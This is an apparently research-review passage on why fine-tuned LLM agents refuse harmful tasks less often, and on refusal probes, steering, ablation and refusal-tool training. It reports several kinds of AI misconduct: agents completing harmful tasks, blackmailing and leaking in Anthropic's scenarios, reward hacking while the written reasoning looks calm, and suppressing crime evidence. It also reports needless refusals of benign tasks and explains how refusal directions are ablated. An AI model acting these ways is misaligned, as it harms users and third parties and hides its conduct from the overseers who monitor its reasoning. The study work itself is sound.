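Every model completed more harmful tasks after agent training. Greater ability explains part of this increase, which Hahm and colleagues describe as a loss of refusal. On the web tasks, refusals rose slightly in GLM and Qwen. Converted from percentages to counts, Qwen's completed harmful tasks rose from 9 to 36 of 63, and its refusals rose from 2 to 8. If no run counted as both a completion and a refusal, Qwen's failures without a refusal fell from 52 to 19, so its whole increase came from greater ability. Llama completed 24 more harmful tasks, with 15 fewer refusals and 9 fewer failures without a refusal, so less refusal and greater ability both contributed.

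GLM and Qwen refused almost nothing before the web training, so it could hardly lower their refusal rates. One reason may be the web agents' system prompt, which tells them to try not to reject the user's demands. The prompt was the same before and after training, so it can't explain the change by itself, but training may have made Llama follow it more closely. The code results are better evidence that refusals weaken, because refusals fell in all five models, though by only about 3 points in Qwen and GPT-4o-mini.

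The paper reports two sets of results for the fine-tuned Llama web agent on harmful tasks. One table gives a completion rate of 61.9% and a refusal rate of 7.9%, while another gives 76.2% and zero. The rise in harmful completion is clear with either figure, but the results are too inconsistent to support conclusions about small differences between models.

The damage may also have little to do with agent training in particular. According to *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems made them considerably less safe in chat, though training on harmful examples did more damage. Hahm and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on harmless data without tool use, so they can't show how much of the effect comes from agent data.

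However, chat safety tests may not detect everything that agent training changes. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) compares four fine-tuned models, one trained on ordinary tool use. Their scores on general tests such as TruthfulQA fell by similar amounts, and their MMLU scores didn't fall, but the models differed clearly in how often they misbehaved as agents.

### What remains inside the fine-tuned agents

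Before the web training, every refusal that Llama 3.1 8B gave on WebDojo began with "I cannot". Afterwards, its most likely opening tokens were ones that start an action. When Hahm and colleagues forced the fine-tuned agent to begin each response with "I can't", it completed none of the harmful web tasks. The reported refusal rate of 100% means little, because their scoring counts any response that opens this way as a refusal, but the fall in completed tasks is real. The same opening cut completed benign web tasks from 22.4% to 10.3%. It was much less effective in the code agent, which still carried out 48% of the risky requests.

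Their proposed remedy, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), begins the agent's response with a less blunt sentence. Another language model proposes sentences stating that the agent helps with constructive tasks and refuses harmful ones. The researchers test each sentence on a few harmful and benign tasks, feed the best ones back to the model as examples, and repeat. At run time, the software inserts the best-performing sentence. On average, this raised refusals of harmful tasks by 68 points for web agents and 45 points for code agents, and lowered success on benign tasks by about 2 points. It worked less well on the Llama code agent, which still refused only 36% of risky requests.

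The Llama web agent refused 79% of harmful tasks when a sentence optimised for the start of its response was added there, compared with 14% when one optimised for the end of the user's message was added there instead. So fine-tuning hadn't erased the agent's ability to refuse, and a suitable opening could bring back many of the refusals. Adding the sentence doesn't change the weights, though, so anyone running an open-weight model can leave it out.

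Hahm and colleagues also looked for a harm signal inside the agents. They averaged activations over each chat request, trained a linear classifier to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones, and applied it to the harmful web tasks. A positive score means the classifier labels the activation harmful.

| Fine-tuned web agent | Average over the input | Last token before the response | Last token with PING |
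|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.14 | −4.87 | 2.29 |
| GLM-4 9B | 3.93 | −6.88 | 0.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.45 | −8.18 | 3.91 |

All three agents still showed a harm signal at the input but not at the decision position. This resembles the separation of harm and refusal that Zhao and colleagues found in chat models. It fits the account in which a model detects harm but the detection doesn't lead to a refusal.

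The classifier measures this poorly, however. It gives high scores to openly harmful words such as "hacking tools", so a high average may reflect vocabulary more than the model's judgement. It was trained on averages, and a single formatting token at the end of a prompt may score low whatever the request. The PING sentences mention harm and refusal, which could raise the last-token score without changing how the model assesses the task.

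Steering along the classifier's direction, which was learned from chat, provides some causal evidence that this direction can still produce refusals after agent training. At one strength, the Llama agent refused 96% of harmful tasks but also 98% of benign ones. Steering distinguished well between harmful and benign tasks only in Qwen, whose refusals of harmful tasks rose from 12% to 45% while it refused no benign ones. Qwen's success on benign tasks still fell from 76% to 63%.

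### Training refusal as one of the agent's actions

Agent training could also include refusal from the start. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) proposes MOSAIC, a framework in which the agent writes a plan at each step. It can then write a separate safety check covering concerns such as harmful intent, sensitive data and whether the action can be undone. Finally, it calls an ordinary tool, calls a refusal tool or gives its answer. The refusal tool takes a written reason and ends the run, so the agent selects refusal as it would any other action, such as sending an email.

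The training uses reinforcement learning on tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a set of about 2,000 harmful, harmless and mixed agent tasks. The model attempts each task four times. A judge, GPT-4o, reads the attempts in pairs and picks the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt earns a point for each win and half a point for each tie:

reward(i) = wins(i) + ½ × ties(i)

Four attempts make six pairs, and each pair contributes one point, so the average reward is always 6/4 = 1.5. Training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely. Two smaller terms reward correct formatting and penalise long responses.

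Agarwal and colleagues used pairwise judgments in training because a single score may not distinguish an agent that refuses immediately from one that follows a malicious instruction for several steps and then stops. In their comparison on Qwen 2.5 7B, the model refused 87% of harmful tasks when trained this way, against 79% when trained with a separate score for each attempt.

The judge can also reward the wrong behaviour. In one printed example, a user asks for a summary of research on sound therapy. The attempt that found and read a research file scored 2.5, but an outright refusal scored 2, above the average of 1.5. Training would therefore have reinforced the refusal, contrary to the judge's instructions that agents shouldn't refuse harmless tasks.

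The table shows the three open-weight models before and after training. The harm and benign scores come from *AgentHarm*, and the benign score covers only tasks that the model didn't refuse. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks each model completed on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench.

| Model | Harm score | Harmful tasks refused (%) | Benign tasks refused (%) | Benign score | Ordinary tasks completed (%) |
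|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 74 → 87 | 13 → 15 | 0.51 → 0.61 | 90 → 84 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 86 → 89 | 13 → 23 | 0.66 → 0.70 | 44 → 85 |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 94 → 88 | 43 → 19 | 0.77 → 0.75 | 78 → 91 |

Only Qwen 2.5 became much safer on these tasks. Its harm score fell mostly because it refused more often. On tasks it didn't refuse, the score fell only from 0.58 to 0.52. Qwen3 mainly became more reliable, because it stopped getting stuck in long reasoning. Training made Phi-4 less cautious, which greatly reduced needless refusals but raised its harm score.

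Counting refused benign tasks as zero gives a fairer measure of usefulness. For Phi-4, this score rises from 0.57 × 0.77 ≈ 0.44 to 0.81 × 0.75 ≈ 0.61. It also rises for Qwen 2.5, from 0.44 to 0.52, but falls slightly for Qwen3, from 0.57 to 0.54.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that explicit safety checks are necessary because a version of Qwen 2.5 trained without them refused only 59% of harmful tasks. But the trained Qwen3 wrote a safety check on just 0.1% of its turns and still refused 89%, so a model that already reasons at length may not need a separate check. Even in Qwen 2.5, attacks that hid instructions in tool outputs succeeded less often against the version trained without checks (24%) than against the version trained with them (33%).

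### GPT-4o and GPT-5 with the scaffold only

Agarwal and colleagues didn't train GPT-4o or GPT-5. They compared each model with and without the scaffold, meaning the instructions for the loop and the refusal tool. The open models' starting figures seem to include the scaffold already, because those models were writing safety checks before training. The GPT results therefore measure the effect of adding the scaffold, while the open models' results seem to measure the effect of training with the scaffold already in place.

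| Model | Harm score | Harmful tasks refused (%) | Benign tasks refused (%) | Benign score | Ordinary tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.31 → 0.07 | 0 → 92 | 0 → 19 | 0.80 → 0.75 | 89 → 93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 → 0.06 | 0 → 91 | 0 → 24 | 0.68 → 0.73 | 98 → 99 |

Agarwal and colleagues write that neither model ever refused a harmful request without the scaffold. Their own harm scores make this hard to believe. GPT-5 scored 0.68 on benign tasks but only 0.11 on harmful ones of similar difficulty. If the models were equally competent at both, the share of harmful tasks they carried out would be roughly

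GPT-4o: 0.31 / 0.80 ≈ 39%

GPT-5: 0.11 / 0.68 ≈ 16%

On that estimate, GPT-4o didn't carry out about 61% of harmful tasks and GPT-5 about 84%. Lower competence on harmful tasks probably doesn't explain this, because with the scaffold, the models had harm scores of 0.67 and 0.57 on the harmful tasks they didn't refuse. The most likely reason for the zero refusal rate is that only calls to the refusal tool counted as refusals, and the models without the scaffold had no such tool, though they may have declined in words.

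Other measurements also make a true refusal rate of zero unlikely. The three closed models that Nawal and colleagues tested withheld the call on 56–79% of harmful requests when they had no refusal tool. GPT-4o-mini refused 40% of risky code requests before Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned it. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, closed models that read both images and text failed to refuse an average of 26.3% of harmful requests with tools and 22.1% without them. These measurements used different models and tasks, so they can't establish the correct figures for GPT-4o and GPT-5.

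The change in harm scores measures the scaffold's effect better than the change in refusals does. The harm scores change a lot for GPT-4o but only a little for GPT-5. The scaffold also lowers the benign score, from 0.80 to 0.61 for GPT-4o and from 0.68 to 0.55 for GPT-5 when refused benign tasks count as zero, although Agarwal and colleagues say that the safety gains don't reduce usefulness.

They also say that their trained open models consistently outperform both closed models without the scaffold. But instructions hidden in tool outputs succeeded against GPT-5 only 3% of the time, compared with 33–43% for the trained open models.

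### Ablation after agent safety training

These training studies show changes in behaviour but not which internal mechanism produces the new refusals. MOSAIC might strengthen the refusal direction already present in the chat model, or it might teach the agent to choose the refusal tool through a separate mechanism. Ablating the chat refusal direction after training would help distinguish these possibilities. If the agent then stopped refusing, its refusals would depend on what that direction carries. Otherwise, the training would have added something that the ablation doesn't affect.

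Gupta and colleagues did not give the models they ablated any safety training for agent work. An October 2026 search of preprints found no study that ablates a refusal direction after agent-specific safety training, so the decisive comparison is missing.

A convincing experiment would ablate the same model before and after the training. It would test a refusal direction estimated from chat, another estimated from tool use, and a random direction as a control. It would count written refusals, calls to the refusal tool and harmful tool calls separately, because ablation could remove the phrase "I cannot" while the model still calls the refusal tool. It would also need benign tasks to check whether ablation makes the model less capable.

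## Harm that depends on decisions made during the task

An agent might accept a reasonable request and do harm several tool calls later because of something it found or overlooked, or a shortcut it chose. The view that harm depends on judgments made throughout the task concerns these later decisions, which the intervention experiments did not test.

### Four kinds of harm

Harm in agent work comes in at least four kinds, which differ in when it becomes visible:

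- An openly harmful request states the harm in the instruction. Nearly all the tasks used in the ablation experiments are of this kind.
- Distributed harm consists of steps that each look innocuous. An agent might find a woman's address, check when she gets home and order a delivery to her door. Only the combination suggests stalking.
- Harm discovered midway comes to light in a tool's output. The remote worker imagined by Lermen and colleagues, who finds while sorting out a company's taxes that its revenue is illegal, is an example. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of when agents should decline to act, has a category for such cases, in which nobody could have foreseen the harm from the request and the agent should halt as soon as it finds out.
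- Unrequested harm is a harmful action that the agent chooses itself, often as a means to a legitimate goal.

Some cases fall between harm that is obvious from the request and harm that depends on decisions made during the task. *DiscernBench* (2026) defines hidden harm as harm from a request that sounds reasonable but would have non-obvious consequences for other people. A careful model could work out that harm before its first tool call, but the request contains none of the alarming words that a harm direction may partly track.

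The notation in *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) makes it easier to say what ablation can change in each case. Let c_t be the context at step t, meaning the tool specifications and the whole history of instructions, calls and outputs. If x(c_t) is the residual stream at that step's decision position, its component along the refusal direction is

h_t = r̂ · x(c_t)

Ablation sets h_t to zero at every step, so it can change a later decision only if h_t would otherwise have risen at that step and influenced the action. When a request is openly harmful, h_1 should be high because c_1 already contains the harm. When the harm emerges later, h_1 should be about as low as in a harmless task, and whether h_t rises afterwards is an empirical question. Most researchers estimate r̂ from chat prompts or from the first decision with tools, so their results mainly concern h_1.

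### How much is settled at the first response

Rodríguez and colleagues provide some evidence on timing by comparing single responses with complete runs on AgentHarm. The average gap between the refusal rates was small (0.063), but many individual requests could still have had opposite outcomes in the two tests, so they also compared the tests request by request.

| Model | Refusal rate, one response | Refusal rate, whole run | Correlation by request | Requests with the same outcome (%) |
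|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.347 | 0.335 | 0.784 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.166 | 0.199 | 0.618 | 85.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.075 | 0.316 | 0.490 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.595 | 0.659 | 0.896 | 92.6 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.393 | 0.400 | 0.825 | 90.9 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.690 | 0.619 | 0.887 | 94.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.592 | 0.576 | 0.894 | 93.4 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.759 | 0.697 | 0.803 | 86.9 |

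Across all models, the correlation was 0.817 and the outcomes matched on 88.5% of requests. Differences between models inflate a pooled correlation, but the correlation was also above 0.78 within six of the eight models.

These figures rule out an agent that decides afresh at every step. Qwen3 8B refused 34.7% of requests in a single response. With the same independent chance of refusing at each of five steps, it would have refused far more often over a run:

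1 − (1 − 0.347)⁵ ≈ 0.88

Only 33.5% of the runs ended in a refusal. Whether the model refuses seems to depend mostly on the request and is usually clear from its first response.

Llama 3.1 8B is different. Let a be the share of requests that it accepted in one response but refused over the whole run, and b the share that changed the other way. The rates differ by 0.240 and the outcomes disagree on 23.9% of requests. If the request-level outcomes follow the average rates closely, then

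a − b ≈ 0.240

a + b ≈ 0.239

so b is close to zero, and nearly every disagreement was a request that the model first accepted and later refused. That is what an agent that begins a task and then stops would produce. The different prompt format and tools in the whole-run test could produce it too, which is why Rodríguez and colleagues call the comparison indicative rather than controlled. The same calculation for Qwen3 32B gives about 9% of requests changing towards refusal and 5% changing away from it. Extra steps shouldn't undo an initial refusal, so the 5% suggests how much disagreement comes from chance and the change of format.

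The two tests agree partly because an agent that refuses in its first response normally ends the run there, so both tests record the same event. Runs in which the agent made a first call are more informative, but few of these seem to have ended in a refusal, except with Llama 3.1 8B. The agents may have decided at the start whether to comply, or they may have failed to reconsider when they should have.

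The comparison provides very little evidence about the other kinds of harm. AgentHarm's requests generally state their purpose, so a model can decide early whether to refuse. A request to sort out a company's taxes, however, gives the model nothing to refuse at the start. We can't use a low refusal rate at the first response to predict what the agent will do if the accounts later reveal a crime.

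### Security agents that examine their target

Security work partly tests whether agents act on what they learn. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) ran eight frontier models as agents and asked them to look for flaws in websites belonging to government, healthcare, power grids or transport. The researchers argue that agents should always refuse offensive security work in these sectors.

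The benchmark has three levels of difficulty. The easiest uses bare demonstration pages with 20 known flaws, and the middle level places realistic pages with the same flaws inside real production websites. The hardest uses features of unmodified live websites, and the agents' task is only to investigate and write a test plan. The researchers also varied the web address, so that a demonstration page could appear under a real domain and a real website could appear to run on the user's own machine.

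Automated judges scored refusal separately from "awareness", which here means that the agent examined the target before deciding, not that it recognised an attack. Jones and colleagues also cut off each record after the first page had loaded and asked the model whether the site looked like a real system or a test. The percentages in the table are all for pages under real domains.

| Model | Refused, demonstration page | Identified realistic page as a real system | Refused, realistic page |
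|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 82 | 62 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100 | 98 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 74 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 61 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 | 25 | 5 or less |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99 | 73 | 5 or less |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3 | 35 | 5 or less |

Eight models attempted each of 20 tasks five times on realistic pages, for a total of 800 runs. The agent examined the target and then refused in only 18 runs (2.3%), of which 13 were by GPT-5.2 and three by GPT-5.1 Codex. Even GPT-5.2 examined the target before only 13 of its 62 refusals (21%). On the live websites, six of the eight models never refused, although they examined the target in 98–100% of runs.

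The wording of the request seems to have mattered more than anything the agents found. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the task on every demonstration page and on none of the realistic ones. When Jones and colleagues asked models why they had complied at the two harder levels, the most common reasons included the permission and limits in the prompt. On the live websites, the models also cited a defensive purpose in 69% of their explanations, though the prompt never stated one. Explanations given afterwards are weak evidence of what caused a decision, but the reversal in refusal rates doesn't depend on them.

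The judges' scoring also links awareness and refusal. An agent that refuses immediately is scored as unaware because it has had no chance to examine anything, while an agent that carries out a test has almost always looked. Asking whether a system is real or a test draws attention to the answer, a weakness similar to that of the risk questions Tang and colleagues put to their agents. Some compliant runs are not clear failures, because hospitals do hire security testers and an agent can't verify that it has permission.

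This is still not quite a test of harm discovered midway, because the real domain appeared in the request and the page mostly confirmed it. The version with a local address comes closer, because the address suggested a test machine and only the page showed that the site was real. The models recognised this at most 15% of the time. Ablation would have little refusal to remove in such a case, because an agent that misses the evidence has no reason to refuse.

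*I must delete the evidence* (2026) studies agents whose instructions call for suppressing evidence of fraud and violent crime. It sorts 160 responses, ten from each model, into four categories. In two of them, the agent followed the instructions, either reasoning explicitly about the illegality or not mentioning it. In the neutral category, the agent didn't follow the instructions but also didn't try to report the crime or help the employee in danger. The fourth category is labelled ideal. In two cases Grok-4 suppressed the evidence of fraud but not that of the violent crime, so an agent can treat two harms differently within one task. A single gate with a threshold could produce the same split if violent crime gave a higher harm reading, so the behaviour alone isn't evidence for one account over another.

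### Refusal within the reasoning

Many current agents write out their reasoning before each tool call, so a single step may contain several points where the model could decide to refuse. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for those points in chat. For each request, they generated five chains of thought and five answers from each chain, then scored the answers from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

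Fixing the chain of thought made the outcome more predictable in all four models. The average standard deviation of the scores fell from 0.212 to 0.108 in the Llama 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and from 0.045 to 0.003 in gpt-oss 20B. The choice of chain affected the outcome, so the models hadn't fully decided before they began to reason.

They then took requests on which different chains of reasoning led to different outcomes and had the model rewrite the rest of its reasoning from successive sentences onwards. In the distilled Llama model, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For one request about identity theft, an opening that treated the question as the model's own puzzle led to an average score of 0.98, while one that described someone asking for help led to 0.00. In gpt-oss 20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually. This may be because OpenAI trained that model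 to reason about safety policies, whereas the distilled model learned by imitation, but the models also differ in size and architecture.

The activations also give some reason to doubt that refusal depends on one place. Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated two directions, one from the end of the prompt and one from the chain of thought. The directions generally had quite a low cosine similarity, but ablating either one reduced refusals. The table gives the percentage refused among 487 test requests and the average compliance score on 24 requests that all four models had originally refused.

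| Model | Refused, no ablation | Refused, prompt direction | Refused, reasoning direction | Score, prompt direction | Score, reasoning direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 38.7 | 10.1 | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B | 29.8 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.0 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 93.4 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The reasoning direction worked far better in the distilled Llama model, but in the other three models the prompt direction had a slightly larger effect on the 24 requests. The prompt direction's score in gpt-oss is low mainly because many outputs were unfinished and counted as zero. The 60.1% that finished averaged about 0.94 (0.562 / 0.601).

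The experiment can't show whether these models decide once at the end of the prompt and again while reasoning, because each ablation removed its direction at every token. The low similarity between the two directions may reflect differences in the text used to compute them. Chains of thought that end in refusal often discuss policy and the law, so averages over their text will differ from averages over a few formatting tokens, even if both feed the same decision. The experiment also had no random-direction control, and none of the models had tools. The lesson for agents is that a direction estimated before the reasoning begins may miss part of what makes a reasoning model refuse.

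### Harm that nobody requested

The best-known tests of unrequested harm come from Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*. In one scenario, a model handling email for a fictional company learns that an executive plans to replace it and that he is having an affair. The model can blackmail him, though nobody asks it to. In a related scenario, it can leak confidential documents. The concern extends beyond invented scenarios because in 2026 agents under evaluation at AI companies broke into real outside systems.

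The effect of ablating refusal here is unclear. An agent that doesn't blackmail the executive isn't declining a request, so its restraint may not involve the refusal direction. But Arditi and colleagues allow that the direction may partly represent harm. If it does, the agent's own plan could activate it, and ablation might increase blackmail. No published study seems to have ablated a refusal direction in these scenarios, but several have changed other internal representations.

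In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), strengthening or weakening Claude's representations of emotions changed how often the model engaged in blackmail and in reward hacking (passing a test by cheating instead of doing the task). The Decoder reports that steering towards desperation increased reward hacking and steering towards calm reduced it. Under stronger desperation steering, the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed methodical and calm. So an internal state can influence harmful conduct in a way that someone monitoring only the agent's written reasoning would miss.

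An informal replication, *Gemotions*, tried the blackmail scenario on Gemma 4 31B. The model blackmailed in 86% of unsteered runs, 89% with added desperation, 82% with added calm and 91% with calm subtracted. The order matches Anthropic's finding, but the effect is small. Even with 100 runs in each condition (a figure assumed for illustration), the 95% interval for the difference between 91% and 82% would just include zero:

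0.09 ± 1.96 × √(0.91 × 0.09 / 100 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 100) ≈ 0.09 ± 0.094

The published summary also shows no steering along a random direction, and with such a high baseline there was little room for an increase.

*TrustMI* (2026) steered six open-weight models to change how much they trust their users, and used both the blackmail and leaking scenarios. In separate tests with injected attacks, the attacks succeeded in 14.3% of unsteered runs with Qwen 3.5 9B. The strongest steering in one direction cut this to 1.1%, but equally strong steering in the opposite direction also cut it, to 9.3%. If trust alone explained the result, the two directions should have had opposite effects, which shows why a control matters. In OLMo 3.1 32B, steering cut successful attacks from 11.4% to 2.2%, but the model's score for useful work under attack also fell, from 25.4% to 17.7%.

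These studies show that something inside a model can make unrequested harm more or less likely, but they don't connect it to refusal. Ablating a model's refusal direction could leave intact whatever normally restrains it from blackmail, and a model that still has the direction could commit blackmail anyway.

### Ablating one step at a time

A stepwise ablation test could distinguish the accounts. Researchers would build pairs of tasks that are identical up to a chosen step, say the fifth, where a tool output either reveals harm or doesn't. In the tax example, the ledger would show lawful revenue in one version and the proceeds of crime in the other. They would run the unmodified agent, save the context before each decision, and restart the agent from each saved context with the direction ablated at one step, at every step or not at all.

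As a control, researchers could follow Nawal and colleagues and apply a random direction, orthogonal to the one being tested, at the same strength and to the same prompts. The following predictions assume that the unmodified agent usually refuses an openly harmful request at once and sometimes stops after discovering harm at step 5.

| Ablation applied at | Openly harmful request | Harm revealed at step 5, if one gate serves every step | Harm revealed at step 5, if later judgment is separate |
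|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 only | More runs begin | No change | No change |
| Step 5 only | Little change | Fewer stops | No change |
| Every step | More runs begin | Fewer stops | No change |
| Random direction | No change | No change | No change |

Ablating the refusal direction only at step 1 would also show whether refusal returns at later steps. If the agent begins an openly harmful task and then stops at step 2, the refusal mechanism is active at each decision. If it completes the task, either it decides whether to refuse only at the first step, or its own first tool call led it to treat the remaining steps as acceptable.

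Researchers would need to score each decision separately, as a harmful call, a harmless call, a written refusal, a question to the user, a referral to somebody with authority, or a malformed call. *DiscernBench* already separates cooperating, refusing and escalating. Scoring only final outcomes would mix these categories up and hide effects that pass from one step to another. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that a step can have almost no direct effect on the outcome but a large total effect, because it changes what the agent decides later. For instance, an ablated agent might open a file it would otherwise have left alone, and the file might then lead it to cause harm. To separate direct from total effects, researchers would score the next action from the saved context and then let the run continue.

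Confining an ablation to one step is difficult because attention reads from earlier positions, where the direction is still intact, and could bring in information about harm in a form that the ablation doesn't remove. Researchers would therefore need two versions of the test, one that ablates the direction only in the current step's tokens and one that reprocesses the whole history with the direction ablated. If only the second version reduced refusals, the decision to refuse would depend on what the model had computed earlier.

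Benign tasks in which the agent should stop for a harmless reason would also be useful. *AgentAbstain* includes cases in which an essential tool fails or two sources contradict each other, and the agent should stop and report the problem. If ablation at step 5 also made agents continue after a tool failed, it would have weakened stopping in general. Because ablation can make agents worse at harmless work, the researchers would also have to check that the agent still completes the lawful version of each task.

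The main practical obstacle is that agents rarely stop midway. A paired test needs at least six changes in one direction to reach p < 0.05, since 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03. If 2.25% of runs contain a late refusal, as in the security tests, and ablation removes all of them, six changes would take about 6 / 0.0225 ≈ 267 matched pairs of runs. More pairs would be needed if ablation removed only some of the refusals. GPT-5.2 stopped after looking more often than the other models, but outsiders can't alter its activations. Llama 3.1 8B would be a better candidate if its extra refusals over whole runs come from later steps. At a rate of 24%, about 25 pairs would be enough. Agents trained to check their actions at each step, as in MOSAIC, might also supply more late refusals.

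As of October 2026, no published study seems to have run this test on harmful tasks. Gupta and colleagues propose future work that would evaluate agents over several steps, target interventions at particular layers and token positions, and place harmful instructions in tool outputs, which their single-step design didn't allow. The nearest method is in *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), which measures the effect of steering at every step of every run, not only at steps selected by a trigger, but scores success at ordinary tasks. *RealControlBench* (2026) reuses a fixed steering vector over several turns to make agents ask for missing information or hold back when they lack a suitable tool. Together, these studies supply most of the methods needed to test a refusal direction in tasks where the harm appears late.
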